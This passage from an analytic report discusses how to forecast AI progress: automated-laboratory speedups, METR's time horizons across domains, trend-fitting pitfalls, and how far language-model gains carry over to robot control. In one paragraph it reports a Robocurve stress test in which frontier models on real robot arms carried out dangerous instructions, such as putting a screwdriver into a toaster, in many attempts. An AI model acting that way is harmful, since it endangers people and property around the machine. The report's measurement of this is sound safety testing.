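| Choices by people | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 in both |

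The groups cover different problems, so the baseline doesn't explain all of the difference. Only seven of the results came from new physical experiments on both sides. Most of the others, including the factor of 100, came from replaying stored data. About 60% of the automated-laboratory studies that Adesiji and colleagues found had no direct benchmark, and teams with disappointing speed-ups may have been less likely to publish one.

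Even within one study, the measured speedup depends on the target. A robot searching for tough barrel-shaped structures was 18 times faster than an evenly spaced grid search at matching the grid's best design. When the target was the best design the robot's algorithm found within a time limit, the speedup rose to 56 times.

The Smart Dope laboratory shows another way to get a high speedup figure. It first ran 150 evenly spread experiments on quantum dots, which are tiny light-emitting crystals. Its algorithm learned from all of these, then beat the best result within four more experiments. The reported speedup is 37.5, which is 150 divided by 4. This fairly measures how quickly the algorithm improved on existing data. But a laboratory starting from nothing would have needed all 154 experiments, so the figure doesn't mean it would finish 37 times sooner.

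For most forecasts, the best baseline is what skilled people would otherwise do, but there is little evidence on this. Both results in the last row of the table are weak, because one comes from a computer model with a single adjustable temperature and the other compares people with random choice, which was slightly faster. A better comparison used recorded results for a chemical reaction with ten adjustable features. Over the first five experiments, 50 expert chemists got yields 15% higher than the algorithm's. By the fifteenth, the algorithm was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. The value of automation would therefore have depended on how many experiments a project had money for.

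### When only part of the project gets faster

Acceleration factors count experiments, but a plan needs months or years. If a stage takes a share f of a project's time and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Suppose synthesis takes 30% of a materials project and becomes 10 times faster. The other 70% takes as long as before and synthesis now takes 3%, so the project takes 73% of its original time and is about 1.37 times faster. A ten-year project would finish in 7.3 years.

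The table adds a few variations, in which analysis of the products takes another 20% of the original time.

| Change | Time, compared with before | Whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis 10 times faster | 73% | 1.37 times faster |
| Synthesis takes no time at all | 70% | 1.43 times faster |
| Synthesis and analysis both 10 times faster | 55% | 1.82 times faster |
| Synthesis 10 times faster, but analysis takes twice as long | 93% | 1.08 times faster |

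The last row is a real risk because a faster laboratory produces more samples for someone to check. A-Lab made its materials in 17 days, but the dispute over what they were lasted more than two years. Better software for identifying disordered crystals might have settled that dispute sooner, while more robots would not have.

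## Comparing rates of progress across fields

Waymo counts crashes per million miles, protein designers count hits and weather centres measure errors in degrees, so their figures don't show which field is improving fastest. In July 2025, METR tried to put several fields on one scale in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which converts results from driving, mathematics, science questions and computer use into time horizons, the unit METR had developed for software.

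### How METR's cross-field study worked

METR relied almost entirely on existing results. It looked for benchmarks with public scores for many leading models and some basis for estimating how long each task takes a person. It counts nine of them, although its appendix describes ten besides its own software tasks. The human times vary a lot in quality:

| Benchmark | Content | Source of the human times |
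|---|---|---|
| METR's own tasks | Software and research | Timed attempts for most, estimates for about 24 of 170 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | Estimates for an engineer who knows the code |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | Kwa's rule of thumb: 8, 20 or 40 minutes by difficulty |
| MATH | Contest mathematics | Kwa's own times on 28 questions |
| Mock AIME | Harder contest mathematics | A three-hour exam divided among 15 questions |
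| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | Average of two experts' times |
| OSWorld, WebArena | Operating a computer or website | Recorded human demonstrations |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |
| RLBench | Simulated robot arm | Length of the demonstration |
| Tesla's supervised system | Driving | Distance, at assumed speeds |

The formula is METR's usual logistic curve with one addition. On multiple-choice questions, a model that knows nothing still gets a share c right by guessing, so

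P(success) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is again the human time, h the horizon and β the slope. METR states this slope per doubling of task length. A slope of 0.6 means that the odds of failure rise by a factor of e^0.6, or about 1.8, whenever tasks get twice as long. In the formula above, that corresponds to a β of 0.6/ln 2, or about 0.87.

Where METR had scores for single tasks or difficulty levels, it estimated both the horizon and the slope. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which many combinations of horizon and slope could produce. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, roughly the average on its own tasks, and searched for the horizon that matched the score.

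Suppose a benchmark where guessing doesn't help has equal numbers of 5-, 20- and 80-minute tasks. A score of 60% implies a horizon of about 36 minutes if the slope is 0.6 and 31 minutes if it is twice as steep, so the assumed slope hardly matters. But a score of 90% implies more than six hours with the shallower slope and under two and a half with the steeper one. METR warns of large errors when a horizon is far from the typical task length. On METR's own tasks, estimates that assumed a slope were usually within 25% of those from the full method. On LiveCodeBench, where the true slope is much steeper than the assumed one, they exaggerated the growth.

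Driving needed a separate method. METR took the average distance between disengagements from records that Tesla owners contribute, left out software versions with few miles, and gave city and highway driving equal weight. It converted miles into time at 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. If failures occur at a constant rate, once every m minutes on average, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/m). This equals one half at

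t = m · ln 2

A car that averages 100 city miles between disengagements drives for 200 minutes, so its 50% horizon is about 139 minutes.

### What METR found

Horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were 50 to 200 minutes or more and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates, which put them about two years behind. Poor tools may explain part of that gap, since more than 75% of the failures that OSWorld's developers examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks, but scores on WebArena were low too. The horizon for Tesla's system doubled only about once every 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

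The difference between these rates becomes enormous within a few years:

| Doubling time | Gain over three years | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 262,000 times | 1.7 years |
| 4 months | 512 times | 3.3 years |
| 6 months | 64 times | 5 years |
| 20 months (0.6 doublings a year) | 3.5 times | 16.6 years |

A planner who applied the four-month rate to Tesla's system would therefore expect about 150 times too much progress after three years.

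The study gives forecasters of physical systems little evidence. METR draws no conclusion about robots from RLBench and lists getting better data on that benchmark as a future experiment. It had no data on proteins, materials or weather. Driving was the only field measured in actual use, and METR notes that owners may turn the system on only where they expect it to work well. METR also thinks Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the figures that the method requires.

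In 2026, METR still referred readers to these results for other fields. A later comparison, *Think Fast* (2026), measured how well language models answer without writing out their reasoning, and found doubling times from 246 to 387 days across subjects. Some subjects had few benchmarks, so even these differences may be noise. Driving is still the outlier, and its rate is based on data from one company's cars.

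### Why the unit can change the ranking

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, explain why a horizon can grow quickly while a success rate barely moves. If a task has n independent steps and each fails with probability ε, the longest task that succeeds with probability q has about

n = −ln(q) / ε

steps. At a 1% error rate, the 50% horizon is 69 steps. Halving the error rate doubles it to about 138, but success on a 20-step task rises only from 82% to 90%. Both numbers describe the same improvement. The success rate has to slow down as it approaches 100%, whereas the horizon can keep doubling.

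*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) measures progress in office work. Experienced workers judged language models' answers to more than 6,000 kinds of text-based job tasks, and an answer succeeded if a manager would accept it without edits. The task length at which models reached a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in most of the fields METR studied, but the failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve.

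Both figures are correct because length has little effect on success in these tasks. A tenfold increase in length lowered success by only about 7 percentage points from an average of 60%, so a small improvement in success corresponds to a very large increase in length.

Failure rates give a fairer comparison, and some of the trends are easy to convert into them. For software, if the time horizon doubles every four months and the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, the odds of failing a task of fixed length halve about every five months.

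| Field | Time to halve failures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | About 5 months | Converted from the time horizon |
| Robots that handle objects | 16 to 30 months | Projection from growth in training data |
| Tesla's supervised driving | About 20 months | Owners' records |
| Text-based office tasks | 26 to 34 months | Workers' ratings |

Office work would be the fastest field in this table if progress were measured by task length, but it is the slowest by failure rate, behind Tesla's cars. The robot figure is the least reliable because it assumes that training data keep doubling every five months and that a scaling law from small experiments still holds.

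Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to any comparison that treats equal steps on a scale as equal progress. METR's time-horizon estimate rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. If equal steps were equal progress, that one version update would have added more capability than the whole previous history of AI. This is a good argument against ranking fields by "capability", but it is weaker against forecasts about a specified task, such as when a robot will fail at fewer than one fold in a hundred.

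### Where a time horizon stops making sense

On some benchmarks, longer tasks are not much harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, mostly because video length is a poor measure of difficulty. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if the slope relating success to task length was below 0.25 for more than half of the models. The office tasks, with an average slope of about 0.08, would fail that test. METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. By the same reasoning, making 3,648 samples in an automated laboratory counts as many short tasks rather than one long one.

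**People don't do the task.** Nobody predicts a protein's structure from its sequence or calculates a ten-day global weather forecast by hand. A laboratory may need months to measure a protein's structure, but measuring it is a different task from predicting it. Dividing those months by the few minutes a computer takes therefore gives a speed-up rather than a time horizon.

Even for tasks that people do, the time they take may be the wrong scale for comparing fields. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, cites Tamay Besiroglu's calculation that chess programs of the early 1990s already had time horizons of hours or days. The conversion from chess ratings to time is speculative, but those programs plainly couldn't do a day of other work. For robots, Nguyen and Fithian, who reanalysed METR's tasks, suggest that something other than human time may predict difficulty better. The permitted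 error in millimetres is a plausible candidate, because threading a needle takes a person seconds but is very hard for a robot.

**One failure is too many.** METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate p as

h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

With METR's average slope, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a two-hundredth. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours would therefore have a 99% horizon of about 36 seconds. That figure is extrapolated far beyond the data, so it isn't enough evidence to certify a surgical robot.

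### Measures to use instead

The time to halve the failure rate works for most repeated tasks. If failures fall from F₀ to F₁ over a period T, it is

T · ln 2 / ln(F₀/F₁)

If a system's failure rate falls from 10% to 2.5% in 18 months, its halving time is nine months. This figure is reliable only if the task stays the same throughout and there are enough failures to estimate the rate.

Cost per success is a useful measure for work where someone can correct failures, and a buyer can compare it directly with wages. If an attempt costs c, a failure costs a further d, and the success rate is p, the cost per success is (c + (1 − p) · d) / p. Suppose a robot's attempt costs $1 and each failure costs $5 to correct. Raising the success rate from 80% to 95% lowers the cost per success from $2.50 to $1.32.

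Measuring progress in design models requires a hit rate with a fixed definition of a hit. For driving, the most useful measure is the system's crash rate divided by the crash rate of human drivers on the same roads.

| Field | Measure | Latest value | Trend | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% time horizon | About 12 hours, for a model of February 2026 | Doubles every 131 days since 2023 | Good for work that software can score |
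| Computer use | 50% time horizon | 40–100 times below software, 2025 | Similar to software | Few benchmarks |
| Robots handling objects | Success on unpractised tasks | 55% of 312 tasks | None, because tests differ | Company's own test |
| Supervised driving | Miles between interventions | Depends on the mix of roads | Doubled every 20 months up to 2025 | Owners' records |
| Driverless cars | Airbag crashes against human drivers | 82% lower for Waymo | None, because versions are pooled | Strong, with outside checks |
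| Drones | Flights without pilot takeover | Rarely published | None | Weak |
| Protein structure | Accuracy in blind contests | Median of 92 out of 100, 2020 | Flat near the ceiling | Strong |
| Small protein binders | Hit rate | 68%, 2025 | Up from under 1% in 2022 | Developers' own tests |
| AI-discovered drugs | Success in Phase II | 4 of 10 | Too few to tell | Weak |
| Predicted crystals | Formed and new to science | 3 of 34 | None | Small test with all failures reported |
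| Weather | Lead over the physics model | 12 to 24 hours | One large step | Strong |
| Automated laboratories | Experiments saved against a baseline | Median factor of 6 | None, because baselines differ | Mostly replayed data |

### Fitting a trend to a few points

The start date is often the most influential choice. METR's doubling times from 2019 and from 2023 differ so much that their 95% intervals don't overlap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the later period because it better matches the years in which researchers have applied AI to their own work. The reason for choosing a start date should be one that someone could give before seeing the result, as this one is. A forecaster should also report the rate from an earlier and a later start.

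A point on the chart may be based on very little data. *How to game the METR plot* shows that in 2025 only 14 tasks covered the crucial range from one to four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the one- to two-hour tasks and none of the longer ones, and its horizon on the fitted curve was 59 minutes. Replacing a few tasks could have changed that estimate a lot.

The choice of curve matters most for distant dates. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves that matched the past equally well. One, a straight line on the logarithmic scale, reaches a horizon of 125 years of human work between mid-2031 and late 2033. A curve that bends upwards reaches it between mid-2028 and early 2032.

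Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve instead, with its steepest point in June 2025. Such a curve reaches half its maximum at that point, so its ceiling would be at most about five hours. METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, is about 12 hours. The curve was meant to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. It proved at least as fragile as those forecasts, though Ge and colleagues did not offer it as a forecast of their own.

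Testing curves on data that wasn't used to fit them is safer than choosing the one that looks best. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves this way on four measures of language models. It fitted each curve to the early results, scored its predictions for the next six months, added one more result and repeated this. It then checked whether leaving out any single result would change which curve predicted best. Three of the measures had accelerated, and separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted those three best. Several other curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

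The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI points out that the other three concentrate on programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted. METR suspects a similar bias in its own study, because researchers may build benchmarks for fields where they expect progress soon. Averaging the available benchmarks therefore probably overstates how fast AI is improving in a typical field.

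Switching to a new test can also change the measured rate of progress. When METR replaced its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Lewis thinks something similar could explain the apparent acceleration of 2024, because models moved that year from METR's very short tasks to a separate collection of longer ones. The best protection against this problem is to run several old systems on the new test.

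Percentage points are a poor measure of progress for scores near a ceiling. Hit rates for small binders rose from about 1% to 68% in three years, or 22 points a year, and two more years at that pace would give an impossible 113%. Extending a straight line through the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), gives 99%. That isn't a sound forecast either, because the developers used different targets and definitions of success.

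### When to fit no trend

A forecaster should leave the trend out if any of these applies:

- There are fewer than about five comparable results. With three, the 95% interval for a straight line's slope extends 12.7 standard errors each way, compared with 3.2 for five results.
- The task, the definition of success or the permitted human help changed, and no system took both versions of the test.
- Nearly all the scores are close to zero or to the maximum.
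- The chosen scale doesn't predict which tasks are hard.
- The developer selected the tasks after seeing how its system did on them.
- Most of the gain came from a single change of method, as in weather forecasting.

These rules exclude most of the physical and scientific fields in the table. A forecaster can still start from the latest level of performance and try a range of rates from elsewhere. Suppose a robot fails 45% of unpractised tasks, as WALL-OSS-1.0 did, and the target is 1%. The failure rate has to halve about 5.5 times, which would take 7 to 14 years at the rates projected from robot data but just over two years at the rate for software. This range is too wide to give a useful date. Narrowing it requires estimating how much of the progress in language models carries over to robots.

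## Estimating how much language-model progress carries over

Better language models could speed up progress in robotics by four routes, and a forecaster should look for different evidence on each.

| Route | What would have to be true | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model moves the machine itself | It judges position and contact well from images, and responds fast enough | Success on real robots rises with each new general model, with the control software unchanged |
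| It supervises a specialised controller | It notices when the controller is about to fail and has a better move to offer | The pair beats the controller working alone |
| It writes control programs, training code and simulations | Programming holds developers back more than robot time or data does | A new skill takes less engineering time or robot data at the same success rate |
| It plans experiments and reads the results | Choosing experiments takes up much of the project | The project needs fewer experiments or months than with skilled people or a standard algorithm |

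### Moving the robot directly

In *Claude plays robotics*, a study for Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested twelve language models on a range of machines. These included a simulated arm with a gripper, a simulated humanoid, simpler simulated systems such as a pendulum, and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, both simulated and real. Depending on the test, a model set the forces or movements itself, wrote a Python program to set them, trained a controller by reinforcement learning, or gave instructions to a controller someone else had trained.

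The composite score, which averages nearly all of these tests, rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, which was released less than a year later. But the models did badly without a trained controller, which the average doesn't show. On LIBERO, a set of simulated kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, models that moved the arm directly succeeded in 0% to 5.5% of attempts. MolmoAct, a VLA from the Allen Institute for AI, succeeds in 86%, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. No model got the humanoid up from the floor.

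Speed is one reason. A legged robot needs about 83 commands a second to stay upright, and the models produced 0.2 to 0.4, so they were 200 to 400 times too slow. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while a model chose its next command, so the balancing results show what the models could do if they were fast enough. If response speeds doubled every year, closing the gap would take eight or nine years. Models this slow can't directly control a walking robot, though a separate controller can keep a humanoid balanced. An arm bolted to a table doesn't fall over while it waits, so slow responses mostly make its work slower.

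The models also had trouble judging where things were. When the researchers gave Mythos Preview a movable marker that reported the object and distance at any point in the image, its success rate on ten of the LIBERO tasks rose from 6% to 32%. On the real Go2, Claude Opus 4.6 detected a small trash can but misjudged it to be safely off to the left and walked the robot into it.

### What newer models changed

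Two months later, the low success rates for direct control of arms were out of date. Robocurve, which independently tests robots, had models use a real arm to put a block in a bowl. Robocurve's co-founder told Understanding Robots that Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded 5% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 95%. OpenAI hadn't released Astra as a robot model.

The improvement didn't extend to precise work. Astra put the block in the bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). Astra briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 manipulation tasks. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, it did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles into the largest possible number, but struggled with tasks such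 as inserting tubes into a rack, where specialised models were stronger. If a few more of the 42 tasks had required precision, Astra could have lost first place.

A frontier model can already beat a specialised one on unfamiliar tasks. In September, Robocurve tested whether models would refuse dangerous instructions, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that, on real arms, Astra completed 60 of 97 attempts, Fable 5.1 completed 34 of 80, and the VLA MolmoAct2 completed 6 of 71. MolmoAct2 had also failed all 100 attempts in an earlier Robocurve test, so it may be a poor match for these arms, which makes the result weak evidence about VLAs in general.

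The best comparison of successive model versions is from November. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which nine language models wrote code to make a simulated humanoid do ten household and industrial tasks. Each model got five practice runs per task, then ten scored runs in new scenes, for which it could keep its notes and code. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, notes that a separate controller kept the robot balanced.

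| Model family | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Astra | 46.1 (GPT-6) | 71.0 (GPT-6.2) |
| Anthropic's Fable | 29.1 (5.1) | 57.5 (5.2) |

The scores are out of 100 and include partial credit. All nine models could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing packages on the way, and GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect on a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor. The models could also plan the dishwasher, laundry and shelving jobs, but they couldn't reliably pick things up. In 90 attempts they got only five dishes into the dishwasher, and they never got any laundry into the washing machine. Whenever a model moved a box onto a shelf, the robot squeezed it between its palms without closing its fingers.

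Some gains that look like carry-over from language-model progress come from the software between the model and the robot. Robocurve tested the model Astra on standing three bottles upright, then repeated the test with tools that let it adjust its speed and send several commands without waiting for a new response for each. Successes rose from 5 of 10 to 10 of 10, the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average model cost per attempt fell from $164 to $13. The model was the same in both tests, so a comparison of two models is only fair if both use the same control software.

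Results also depend on which commands the model can give the robot. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested Astra on a real two-armed robot for the data company Toloka. When Astra steered the robot from camera images, at about $5 a run, it succeeded 90% of the time on the harder of two object-selection tests, compared with 30% for a conventional control program. When it could only choose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded 25% of the time on the easier test.

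### Why a supervisor can make a good controller worse

Pairing a VLA with a frontier language model could combine the VLA's speed with the language model's broader knowledge. Berman and colleagues had MolmoAct, a VLA, propose each arm movement and let a language model accept, change or replace it. Every language model did far better in this pairing than it had alone, but on the standard tasks, every pair did worse than MolmoAct without supervision.

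A little arithmetic shows why. Let v be the VLA's success rate, a the share of its successful attempts that the supervisor spoils, and b the share of its failures that the supervisor rescues. The pair's success rate is

v · (1 − a) + (1 − v) · b

With v at 86%, a supervisor that spoils 10% of the good attempts and rescues 10% of the bad ones lowers the success rate to 79%. To break even, it has to rescue failures at about six times the rate at which it spoils successes, because there are about six times as many successes. For a VLA that succeeds 95% of the time, the rescue rate has to be 19 times the spoiling rate. Changing one movement can also leave the arm in a position that was rare in the VLA's training data, which makes its next proposals worse.

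When the VLA always fails, v is zero and the supervisor can't do any harm. Berman and colleagues created three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed, and the strongest language models helped a little on these. Mythos Preview did best on the new tasks but worse than two older Claude models on the familiar ones, because it overrode MolmoAct too often. Better judgment about the task is therefore of limited use if the model intervenes when it should leave the controller alone.

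Carry-over by this route should therefore be largest on unfamiliar tasks and should shrink as VLAs improve. A supervisor can also avoid much of the damage by choosing the next stage of a job instead of editing individual movements. The reasoning model in Nvidia's toy assembly tests worked this way, and the robot completed more assemblies with it than without it.

### Writing the programs and training the robots

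The largest measured speed-up is in programming. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams, one with Claude and one without, and asked each to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude finished seven of eight tasks and the other team six. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors, where the other team got stuck until the organisers gave it a hint. The team without Claude was faster at some later steps, including writing a program to steer the robot.

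In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) then gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands.

| Work | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 min 35 s |
| The same four and one more | Not finished | 264 minutes | 12 min 7 s |
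| Fetching the ball autonomously | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Opus 4.1 couldn't do this work alone in 2025, but after nine months of general progress, Opus 4.7 did it about 19 times as fast as the assisted team. That progress therefore carried over strongly to connecting hardware and writing software. However, each human time comes from one team on one day, and an experienced roboticist would have been faster. The Go2 also came with its own walking software, so nobody had to work out how to keep it balanced. Opus 4.7 couldn't adjust each nudge of a ball based on where the last one sent it, which people managed with a hand controller after some practice.

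The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes a test in which none of twelve frontier models wrote robot control programs that matched human-written ones on the first attempt. An agent that could revise its code matched or beat the human programs on four of seven tasks.

Nvidia's ENPIRE goes further and lets coding agents run the whole training process on real robots. Clark, in *Import AI 463*, describes how it works:

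1. Software resets the scene after each attempt and scores the result.
2. A coding agent starts a round of training to improve the robot policy.
3. One or more two-armed robots try the new policy.
4. The agents read the logs, consult published research and change the training code, and the process repeats.

The agents developed policies that succeeded 99% of the time at pushing a T-shaped block into place, putting pins in a box and cutting a zip tie. Larger groups of agents, up to eight, reached high scores sooner. But with more robots, each robot spent more time idle while agents read logs or wrote code. ENPIRE also needs automatic resets and scoring, which are easy to set up for a block on a table but hard for a kitchen where a robot has just failed to cook a meal. The 99% success rate shows that agents can run the process on simple tasks. To measure how much language-model progress carries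 over to robotics, Nvidia would have to give human engineers the same robots and compare how many hours the engineers and the agents each needed.

Simulation could have a larger effect because it might remove the need for most robot recordings. Huxiu describes how Lingxiao Guo gave Astra camera views and movement data from real demonstrations. Astra worked out the camera positions and physical properties and rebuilt the scene in MuJoCo, a standard physics simulator. If policies trained in scenes like this worked on real robots, developers could produce practice data for the cost of computing, but a convincing copy of one scene doesn't show that the policies would work.

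### Automated research and laboratory experiments

AI could speed up fields such as robotics and molecular design indirectly, by doing the research that improves their specialised models. OpenAI's results with its own research agents suggest that some of this is already possible in AI research.

How far language-model progress carries over to another field depends on how much of that field's research happens on a computer. An agent can train a new weather model and test it against past years in one session, whereas testing a new protein design model still means waiting for laboratory results. By the bottleneck formula, if programming takes half of a project's time and becomes 20 times faster, the project becomes only 1.9 times faster. Automated research should therefore help weather models first, then biological design models. In robotics, progress should be limited by how fast someone can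 run the robots.

Frontier models can also choose laboratory experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed recipes for making a protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran more than 36,000 reactions and returned the results to the model, which proposed the next batch. The protein ended up costing 40% less to make than in the best previously published result. People still prepared and loaded the chemicals, and the project optimised production of only one protein.

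The baseline here is the result of an earlier group that didn't have 36,000 reactions to work with, so some of the saving may come from the size of the search. Bayesian optimisation with the same laboratory and number of reactions would be a much better comparison, because automated laboratories already use it. In the reaction study described earlier, expert chemists beat an algorithm in the first few rounds. A frontier model would probably have its largest advantage in those rounds, because it was trained on the same literature the chemists had read.

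### Will frontier models overtake robot models?

Amelia Michael argues in an essay that new frontier models don't usually lead to better robots today. The small language models inside vision-language-action models (VLAs) already identify objects and understand instructions well enough, and a better language model wouldn't improve the robot's movements.

She thinks this could change abruptly. Above some level of ability, frontier models might control robots themselves, build realistic simulations, extract movements from existing video or invent better training methods. These advances might not require much new robot data. A scaling law fitted to today's methods would then underestimate progress, because it would describe an approach that developers had stopped using.

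Michael also gives two reasons it might not happen. Coding agents haven't dramatically accelerated robotics so far, which may mean there is no substitute for collecting real data. Ordinary VLAs might also become good enough first, which would make carry-over largely irrelevant.

In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026), a professor at MIT, focuses more on how quickly robot intelligence could spread. He points out that developers now tailor a model to each type of robot and usually run it on board. A frontier model in the cloud could instead use any connected robot as a tool, much as it uses a web browser. The robot would need no new sensors, motors or chips, only software that passes on images and commands. Millions of existing machines could become more capable at once, even if a dedicated system still did each job better. He concedes that delays and lower reliability are limitations, and that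 the connection could be vulnerable to hackers.

People have used Astra to operate a $150 arm, a two-armed robot and a simulated humanoid, which supports his view to a degree. But Robocurve's improved set-up still took four minutes and $13 to stand up three bottles. At that price and speed, the ease of connecting a model to a robot won't lead to much use outside laboratories.

The opposing view is that physical data remain the limit, because text and ordinary images contain little about force, friction and grip. Pete Florence, Generalist's chief executive, told Understanding Robots that he had worried that robots' ability to generalize came only from the language model inside them. He says GEN-1.5's results are removing that worry, and he credits the physical data. Sunday makes a similar case for its laundry model, ACT-2. According to Clark in *Import AI 466*, the company claims that better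 pretraining lets improvements from a small amount of its own robot data carry over to homes the robot has never seen.

Companies are also spending as if data were scarce. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck* reports that Maniformer, a Chinese company founded in February, has collected over a million hours of recordings and pays people about $12 per usable hour of housework. Generalist, Sunday and Maniformer all have a commercial interest in the view that data is scarce. Epoch AI, which has less of one, finds that the largest manipulation models typically use about 1% as much training compute as frontier models in other fields. It concludes that compute doesn't seem to be holding them back.

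The data argument explains the current failures best. Puzzle pieces, dishes and laundry all require good control of contact, and general models remain poor at them. But the same argument would have predicted slow progress on putting a block in a bowl, where success went from 5% to 95% with a newer frontier model. These observations would help to decide between the two views:

| What to watch | If frontier models are overtaking | If physical data remain the limit |
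|---|---|---|
| General models' success at laundry and puzzle pieces | Jumps with a new release, as the block task did | Stays low until developers add robot data |
| Robot data needed to teach a new skill to 95% success | Drops at several companies soon after a frontier release | Drops gradually as robot datasets grow |
| Policies trained in simulations that AI built | Work on real robots with almost no real recordings | Fail at contact and need real practice |
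| Robot developers' budgets | Shift from recordings to computing and model access | Keep going to recordings |

Isola's claim needs its own test, in which someone connects one unmodified model to, say, ten types of commercial robot and reports how long each robot took to set up and how often it completed ordinary work.

### Putting a number on carry-over

A forecaster can express carry-over as a number c between 0 and 1. At 0, the field keeps its own pace, and at 1 it improves as fast as software does. If r is the field's own pace and s the pace of software, both in halvings of the failure rate per year, then

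combined pace = (1 − c) · r + c · s

For robots that handle objects, r is 0.4 to 0.75 according to the projection from training data, and s is about 2.4. The table applies these values to the earlier example of a robot that must cut its failure rate from 45% to 1%.

| Carry-over c | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 to 14 |
| 0.25 | 4.7 to 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 to 3.9 |
| 1 | 2.3 |

Even modest carry-over makes a large difference, because software has been improving so much faster. Raising carry-over from 0 to 0.25 cuts the longest estimate by more than half.

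The humanoid test gives a rough estimate of c. Missed points fell from 53.9 for GPT-6 Astra to 29.0 for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and Artificial Analysis published the scores on November 25, so missed points were halving about every three months or faster. That is faster than the five months for software and would put c at 1. But the estimate is based on only two versions, which were tested in simulation and scored with partial credit. No model had any success on the laundry task in the same test, so that task gives no sign of carry-over.

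A single value for all of robotics would therefore be misleading. When the hard part is understanding the job, a value between 0.5 and 1 seems reasonable. For grasping and precise insertion, the evidence so far supports a value near 0. Most household jobs require both, so the slower part determines when robots can do them. For a mixed set of unpractised tasks, a sensible starting range is 0 to 0.5, or roughly 3.5 to 14 years. The longer half of that range should get more weight until a general model can load a washing machine.

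## Adding the time from a working system to wide use

The estimate of 3.5 to 14 years for unpractised household tasks ends when a robot can do them reliably. Companies then need permission to sell or operate it, factories to build it, and time to make enough of them. As a first approximation,

date of wide use = capability date + approval time + build-up time − any overlap

Warehouse robots are approved quickly but take years to deploy in large numbers, whereas drugs take years to approve but reach wide use quickly after that.

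### Robots sold and robots at work

Industrial robots have the best statistics. The International Federation of Robotics reports in *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) that factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, up 11%, bringing the number in operation to 5 million. Its forecast for that year, made in 2025, was 575,000, which was at least 4% too low even in a mature market. The federation also counted almost 250,000 professional service robots, up 24%.

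Counts of humanoids are much less certain. For the first half of 2026, the research firm Counterpoint counted just over 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). IDC counted nearly 25,000 and Frost & Sullivan 36,000, as 世界新聞網's *中國人形機器人上半年出貨逾1.9萬台 占全球78%* (2026) reports. If output doubles every year, a forecast that starts from the highest count puts any later milestone about eight months earlier than one that starts from the lowest.

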